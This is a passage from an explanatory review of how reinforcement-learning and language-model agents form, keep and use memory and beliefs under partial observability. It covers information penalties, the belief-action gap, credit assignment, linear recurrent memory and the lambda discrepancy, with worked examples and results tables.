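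The agents could also use a step to check a belief. Song and Cai scored each belief by its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the agent last checked it, and the agent's stated uncertainty about it. Removing the uncertainty term raised final belief accuracy in the tool tasks from 43.1% to 48.8% but lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%.

Song and Cai attribute such trade-offs to the steps that checking uses up. If an agent has H steps, makes P checks and needs K effective actions, and each action is effective with probability at most η, then

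probability of success ≤ η(H − P) / K

With 20 steps, 10 necessary actions and η = 0.6, an agent that makes 5 checks can succeed at most 90% of the time, and one that makes 15 checks at most 30%. Checks can also raise η, but only if they correct beliefs that affect the agent's actions. Belief accuracy weights all beliefs equally, so it can rise without improving any action. In the tasks about places and objects, where fewer steps depended on one another, a score based only on importance and relevance gave the best accuracy and success.

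An agent can also have the right information and act badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning, as it looked for a key and a door in a small maze. They used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position and whether it had the key, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. With g(s, a) as the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, they divided the expected loss from the action it took, a*, into two parts. One is the value of perfect information about the state. The other is the loss from not taking the best action given the belief:

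belief–action gap = maxₐ E[g(s, a)] − E[g(s, a*)]

Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268 as the model's actions became more consistent with its apparent beliefs. But those beliefs became vaguer, and the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The probe's accuracy in predicting the model's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on states it was not trained on.

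These figures are rough. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two scales may differ. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of actions, compared with 25% by chance. The whole maze was also visible to the model, so it had nothing hidden to track. The model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. After that, it no longer needed to represent its position, which may be why its beliefs became vaguer.

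### What reward training adds and removes

Reward training can improve an agent's beliefs when the reward depends on them. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), one model writes down beliefs and their uncertainty, and an agent acts on them. During reinforcement learning, the score for correct beliefs rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 and the task score from 0.55 to 0.78. But correct beliefs were part of the reward, so this doesn't show that rewarding task success alone would have improved them. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that recurrent agents form internal states closer to the ideal belief when they also learn to predict.

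In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to information that does not affect the reward. They trained small networks to predict sequences governed by two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task that depended on only one. They measured whether they could still read the other variable from the network's activity, whether it still influenced decisions, and how much of the variation in activity it accounted for. The table compares two kinds of further training that earned the same reward, with 1 as the level before that training. Its first column covers only the information that matters for later tokens but not for the next one.

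| Further training | Information still readable | Influence on decisions | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Imitating example answers | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

After imitation training, the network still contained most of the information but had largely stopped acting on it.

The penalty explains why the other network kept using a variable that did not affect its reward. Let π₀ be the original model's probabilities, q(a) the expected reward for output *a*, and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

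π(a | history) ∝ π₀(a | history) · exp(q(a)/β)

Two outputs with the same expected reward have the same exponential factor, so they keep the odds they had in the original model. Suppose the original model's odds favored one such output by 3 to 1 when the hidden variable had one value, and the other output by 3 to 1 when it had the other value. A network that ignored the variable could do no better than choose between them evenly, which would incur a penalty of 0.144β. At β = 0.04, tracking the variable is therefore worth about 0.006, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and it would be worth nothing without the penalty.

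Li and colleagues found that even worthless information nearly vanished only after long training with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights. Imitation training then left at most 1.2% of the information that mattered only for later tokens, while a transformer trained on reward with the penalty kept 64% of it under the same weight decay.

Li and colleagues also tested language models from the Qwen family. Further training by the models' developers barely changed how well probes could read the models' beliefs about a hidden process that they had to infer from the sequence in the prompt. Li and colleagues then trained two of the models, rewarding only the class of letter the model chose. With the penalty, preferences between equally rewarded letters eventually returned to those of the original model. Without it, those preferences became 10 to 20 times stronger, so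 the models' choices depended more on a variable that the reward ignored. In the simplest of the artificial worlds, small transformers trained without the penalty instead chose the same output in each class regardless of the history. Both kinds of policy earn the same reward, so value-of-information theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

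## What memory costs a trained network

Fruit flies that evolved to learn better died younger, but reward training rarely penalizes a network for remembering. An LSTM does the same arithmetic at every step whether its units hold a useful cue, a useless one or nothing. Even so, networks don't always acquire memory that would raise their return. Some LSTMs never mastered the T-maze, and one ForkWorld agent did worse with recurrence than without it.

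Four things can limit memory in a trained network, as energy and time do in an animal. The network has limited room for memory, and regularisation, such as weight decay, favours small weights. Training may not supply enough data to show that a memory helps, and the reward for remembering may come so long after the cue that training never connects the two. Limited room and regularisation can act like a penalty on storing information, whereas scarce data and long delays can keep training from finding a memory that is worth having.

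### Putting a price on information

Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, add an explicit charge for information to an agent's objective. The agent minimizes

C + c · I

where C is the average cost of its actions' consequences and I is the mutual information between what it takes in and what it does. The constant c is the price of information (they write it as 1/β). For a reactive agent, I runs from the current observation to the action. For an agent with memory, it runs from the old memory and the new observation to the new memory and the action, so a single price covers both sensing and remembering.

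A simple linear case shows what the price does. An agent sees a number x, which follows a bell curve with variance σ². The number then disappears, and later the agent has to name it, losing half the squared error. If the agent's memory leaves a variance of v, its expected loss is ½v. Such a memory must carry at least ½ ln(σ²/v) nats, so the total to minimize is

½v + c · ½ ln(σ²/v)

The derivative with respect to v is ½(1 − c/v), which is zero at v = c. When c is below σ², the best memory therefore leaves a variance of c. When c is σ² or more, the agent should remember nothing, because the variance can't exceed σ², its value without memory. The table shows the result for σ² = 4.

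| Price per nat | Bits remembered | Expected loss | Loss plus charge for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 2 | 2 |

As the penalty on memory rises, the agent records the number less precisely, and at a penalty of 4 per nat (2.77 per bit) it stops recording the number at all. The threshold exists because the first small amount of information is the most valuable, and even that reduces the loss by only σ² per nat.

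Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, prove a general version for linear systems with Gaussian noise and squared-error penalties. Each independent combination of variables has a value λ, the variance that the observations can explain multiplied by a weight for how much errors in that combination matter. The controller ignores a combination when λ is no greater than c, the penalty on memory. For example, if c is 0.5 and three combinations have λs of 4, 1 and 0.25, the controller keeps 1.5 bits about the first, 0.5 bits about the second and nothing about the third. In a real control task, the λs also change with c, because ignoring a combination lets the system drift into different states.

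A variable that doesn't affect the cost has a λ of zero, so the agent doesn't track it under any positive penalty on information. When the penalty is zero, the theory doesn't determine whether the agent tracks such variables. The GRUs in the T-maze are consistent with this, since they were trained without an information penalty and still carried a lot of information about the irrelevant drifting variables.

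In the symmetric model of individuals switching between phenotypes, the marginal value of information is infinite at zero information, so the best agent keeps some information under any finite penalty. A penalty on information therefore doesn't always produce a threshold above which the best agent keeps none.

### Capacity and weight decay as hidden prices

Fox and Tishby's analysis also covers agents with a fixed memory capacity. In the example, an agent with one bit of memory behaves the same as an agent with unlimited memory and a penalty of 1 per nat. If a network has more memory than it can use, the effective penalty is zero. The blind navigation agents had 3,072 memory values, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain much of what they forgot.

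Weight decay works differently because it depends on the size of the weights, not the number of bits. If a simple recurrent unit multiplies its stored value by a weight *a* at each step, 37% of the value remains after 100 steps when *a* is 0.99, but only 0.6% when *a* is 0.95. Weight decay pulls *a* towards zero, so it mainly shortens how long the unit remembers. Reward pulls *a* the other way only if the stored value is useful. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that worthless information nearly vanished after long training with strong weight decay.

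When a controller is penalized for using information, memory can also appear suddenly as the penalty falls. *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II* (Fox and Tishby, 2016) calculates the best controllers for two weights connected by springs. The controller can push both weights and receives noisy readings of their positions 20 times a second, but it never observes their velocities. As the penalty falls, the best controller with memory passes four thresholds and the best one without memory passes two. At the second and fourth thresholds, the controller with memory starts to remember more. The amount of information it uses jumps, and the loss from its errors drops abruptly.

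Near the second threshold, the optimization has two stable solutions, one that uses memory and one that doesn't, so an optimizer that starts without memory can stay without it even after memory becomes worthwhile. Fox (2016) explains in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can't use information it doesn't attend to and has no reason to attend to information it doesn't use. What the agent attends to and how it uses that information can therefore each be optimal given the other, even when the agent as a whole performs badly.

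### How much memory is worth on standard problems

The effect of any penalty for using memory depends on how much an agent would lose without memory. Cohen and Parmentier report in their introduction that memoryless policies come within 20% of the optimum on 60% of benchmark problems, but their results for individual problems are more favourable to such policies.

| Shortfall of the best memoryless policy over 20 steps | Number of problems |
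|---|---|
| Under 1% | 5 |
| 1–10% | 9 |
| 10–20% | 6 |
| 20–50% | 4 |
| Over 50% | 4 |

The shortfall is below 20% on 20 of the 28 problems, or 71%. The 60% figure better fits another experiment in the paper, in which Cohen and Parmentier tested a policy that uses its full history to choose each action but plans as if it will have no memory afterwards. This policy came within 20% of an upper bound on 16 of the 28 problems, or 57%. A leading solver that plans with full beliefs missed the same bound by more than 20% on 12 problems, so much of the shortfall may be due to a loose bound.

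Percentages like these also depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. A policy that scores 8 when the optimum is 10 falls short by 20%. If every episode also added an unconditional reward of 90, the same policy would fall short by 2%. The library consists mostly of problems with fewer than 20 states, chosen to illustrate or test planning methods, so the 71% isn't an estimate of how often memory matters in general.

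Tao and colleagues included only tasks where memory can improve an agent's performance in their 2025 benchmark. They argue that many popular tests demand little memory. In about half of the simulated walking tasks with hidden variables, for instance, an agent can work out its velocity from a few recent observations. Because they selected tasks where memory would help a lot, their results don't conflict with the finding that it adds little in many small textbook problems.

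### Why acting at random can help

The value of memory also depends on which reactive policies are allowed. The agent in the ambiguous hall did best by moving at random, whereas an agent that can see the full state never needs to randomize. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it opens a door by pressing left and then right. It gets only two presses and sees the same thing before each. A deterministic reactive policy presses the same button twice and always fails. A policy that presses left with probability *p* succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼ when *p* is ½. An agent with memory can always succeed, so the value of memory is 0.75, but a comparison with the best deterministic policy would put it at 1.

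Randomness helps an agent without a clock because it must use the same probability of pressing left at two moments that require different actions. An agent with a clock can press left with probability p₁ the first time and p₂ the second, so it succeeds with probability p₁(1 − p₂). This is linear in each probability, so the best value of each is always 0 or 1. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, the agent presses left, then right, and always succeeds.

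This largely settles a disagreement in the literature. Several studies have found that randomized memoryless policies outperform deterministic ones, and van Zuijlen and Antunes cite Cohen and Parmentier's results to question whether this holds generally. But Cohen and Parmentier study policies that can change with each time step, and at least one of the best such policies is always deterministic, so their results don't show that an agent without a clock can perform as well without randomness.

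Fox and Tishby propose using the price of information to decide how random a reactive policy should be. In their solution, the probability of action *a* after observation *o* is proportional to

π̄(a) · exp(−d(o, a)/c)

where π̄(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall and d(o, a) is the action's expected present and future cost. The formula has the same form as the one for reward training with a penalty for departing from the original model, except that the reference is the agent's own average behaviour. They also found that changing the price can make the best policy alternate between two rules, as the agent at the door would with a clock.

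### How much data a small benefit needs

Noise in the returns can hide the benefit of memory during training. Suppose that returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of *s*, and that memory adds *g* to the average return. Making this difference twice its standard error takes about 8s²/g² episodes with memory and as many without. A handful of episodes is enough if memory raises a success rate from 50% to 100%, but an increase from 50% to 55% requires about 800 for each policy. The foraging animal that learned in addition to reading its reserves gained only 0.04 percentage points of survival, and detecting that would take about 12 million simulated lives with learning and as many without.

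Gradient training doesn't compare complete policies in this way, but the same noise affects its estimates. A network could therefore fail to learn a memory with a small positive value even though nothing penalizes the memory.

How researchers divide the training data among updates also affects learning. In one maze, Tao and colleagues kept the total number of training steps fixed and ran either 64 or 256 copies of the environment at once. Agents generally learned better with more copies, which meant fewer but less noisy updates. Wider networks also helped in a walking task that hid the body's position, though each increase in width helped less than the last. Neither change altered the value of memory, so value-of-information theory alone couldn't have predicted these differences.

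### Remembering a cue and learning what it was for

An agent that must remember something for a long time often must also wait a long time for its reward. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separate these two difficulties. A policy's memory length is the number of recent steps it needs to choose its actions. The credit-assignment length is the number of future steps that must be counted before the best action earns more than every other action. They estimated both lengths for existing tasks and built two new T-mazes.

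| Task | Longest episode tested | Memory length | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Active T-maze | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| T-maze used by Lambrechts and colleagues | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Simulated walking, with reward only at the end | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue at the start and gets immediate feedback on each move. In the active maze, it first has to go and look at the cue, and the reward for doing so comes only at the end. Transformers learned to use a cue from 1,500 steps earlier in the passive maze, but they were no better than LSTMs at long-term credit assignment. The maze in Lambrechts and colleagues' experiments requires both remembering a cue and learning from a late reward, so a network that failed there might have been able to store the cue but unable to learn from the reward.

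Delay weakens learning in two ways. The simplest method of estimating future reward passes information about a reward back only one step per update. In a recurrent network, the learning signal must also pass back through the memory, and in the simple unit described above it shrinks by the same factor as the stored value. A unit with a weight of 0.95 passes back only 0.6% of the signal over 100 steps. Attention gives a transformer a direct path to the earlier observation, which helps it remember but doesn't identify which earlier action led to the reward.

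Ni and colleagues also prove that the best policy never needs a longer memory than its value estimates do. The difference can be large. In one task, an agent has to spend up to 831 steps naming the first card it saw, but it needs a memory of only two steps because it can copy its last answer.

### What a linear memory can hold

Simplifying how memory changes can make it easier to learn. A linear recurrent network updates its memory by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a function of the latest input. Such networks train quickly and do well on tasks with hidden state, which is surprising because Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief about that state, isn't linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain how these networks can still track a belief.

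The explanation uses logarithms. If each state leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one, the sum in Bayes' rule has a single term. Taking logarithms turns the remaining multiplication into addition:

new log-belief = rearranged old log-belief + log P(o | state)

The network doesn't have to scale the probabilities to add up to 1 until the agent needs the belief. In the earlier guessing task, where looks are right 70% of the time, the network only has to add 0.85 to the log-odds for each look that favours one value and subtract 0.85 for each look that favours the other. When the agent's actions change the state, the matrix must depend on the action.

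If the state sometimes jumps unexpectedly, old evidence can mislead. Zhao and colleagues' memory then multiplies the old total by 1 − δ and the new evidence by δ, much like the odour searchers' running average of wind readings. With a suitable δ, the memory's error rate in naming the current state shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε) as jumps become rarer, where ε measures how often they happen. The error rate shrinks as fast with exact Bayesian updating. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes ε log(1/ε) almost seven times smaller.

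This memory needs one unit for every possible state, so ten independent two-valued variables would require 1,024 units, although ten log-odds would be enough if each observation concerned only one variable. The proofs show only what a linear memory can hold. In a small game, the constructed memory supported a strong policy and linear networks could learn to imitate it, but this doesn't guarantee that a network trained only on reward would learn it.

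### When reward doesn't lead an agent to the cue

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows that training can fail to produce a memory that is simple and valuable. An agent has to look at an object near its starting point and later choose the matching arm of a junction. Remembering one bit raises the best possible success rate from 50% to 100%. When agents could see only a 3 × 3 area, the GRU, the LSTM and a newer design called RetNet all stayed at 49–50%. Adding a bonus for seeing new things within an episode raised their success rates to 92%, 98% and 91%, respectively.

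The networks had enough capacity to store the bit and could learn to use it, but they faced the problem Fox describes. Reward improves only when an agent both looks at the object and remembers it, so learning to do just one gains nothing. The bonus gave the agent a reason to look before it had learned to remember. With a 7 × 7 view, which made the object easy to see, the same three networks reached 67–76% without a bonus.

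In a second task, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent can learn from its mistakes. Malegaonkar and colleagues changed only the reward. The table gives success rates for two of the five kinds of memory they tested.

| Reward | GRU | GRU with bonus | RetNet | RetNet with bonus |
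|---|---|---|---|---|
| For reaching the goal only | 14% | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| Also a small penalty for each wrong step | 0% | 17% | 0% | 55% |
| Also for each new step along the path | 31% | 18% | 75% | 61% |
| Also a little for returning to known squares | 3% | 18% | 7% | 55% |

The penalty doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path takes no wrong steps. Yet with the penalty, all five kinds of network fell to zero. They stopped exploring and wandered among squares they had already found to be safe until time ran out. Rewarding progress along the path helped because it directly rewarded agents for remembering what the task required. Rewarding returns to known squares gave feedback just as often but made things worse, so frequent reward isn't enough unless it depends on the right memory.

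The type of network mattered too, but no type was best on every task. In a third task, agents saw ten symbols and had to repeat them in reverse order. The GRU succeeded 90% of the time and RetNet never did, although RetNet had done better than the GRU on the invisible path. The bonus made almost no difference, because every agent saw the whole sequence whatever it did. All the networks used the same settings, so tuning each one separately might narrow some of these gaps. Even so, no network has a single penalty per bit of memory that applies to every task.

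### Detecting hidden state from two estimates of value

An agent in such a trap would benefit from a sign that its observations leave something out. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) derive such a sign from two ways of estimating future reward. The first averages the returns that followed each observation. The second, a one-step estimate, adds the next reward to the existing estimate for the next observation, which assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant from the past. A parameter λ sets the mix, from 0 for only one-step estimates to 1 for only averages. The lambda discrepancy is the difference between the estimates at two values of λ.

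In a simple T-maze, an agent starts on a blue or red square, crosses one corridor square and reaches a junction. The reward of 1 is up after blue and down after red. If the agent always goes up and there is no discounting, its average return is 1 after blue and 0 after red. The one-step estimate for the junction is ½ because the junction looks the same in both cases, so the estimates for the corridor and both starting squares are also ½. For each colour, the average return and the one-step estimate differ by ½, which shows that the colour still matters after it has disappeared from view. If the agent remembered the colour, the two would agree.

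Computing the discrepancy requires only observations, actions and rewards, not knowledge of what the hidden variables are. Allen and colleagues prove that it is zero whenever the observations contain the full state, and that it is almost always non-zero for a broad class of problems with hidden state. An exception occurs in this maze when the agent goes up exactly half the time, because both methods then give ½ for both colours and the discrepancy is zero. If the agent goes up 51% of the time, the discrepancy is 0.01.

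Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy to train memory. They gave a recurrent agent two value estimates, each with a different λ, and trained it to reduce the difference between them as well as to earn reward. On a set of large tasks with hidden state, this agent often did significantly better than a recurrent agent with a single value estimate and never did worse.

The discrepancy responds to hidden variables that affect returns, including some that don't affect decisions. In a longer corridor with discounting, it can also reflect the agent's uncertainty about its distance from the junction, even though moving forward is best everywhere. The discrepancy also depends on what the agent has seen. An agent that never looks at the object near its starting point can't learn to remember it by reducing the discrepancy, so it would still need a reason to explore.
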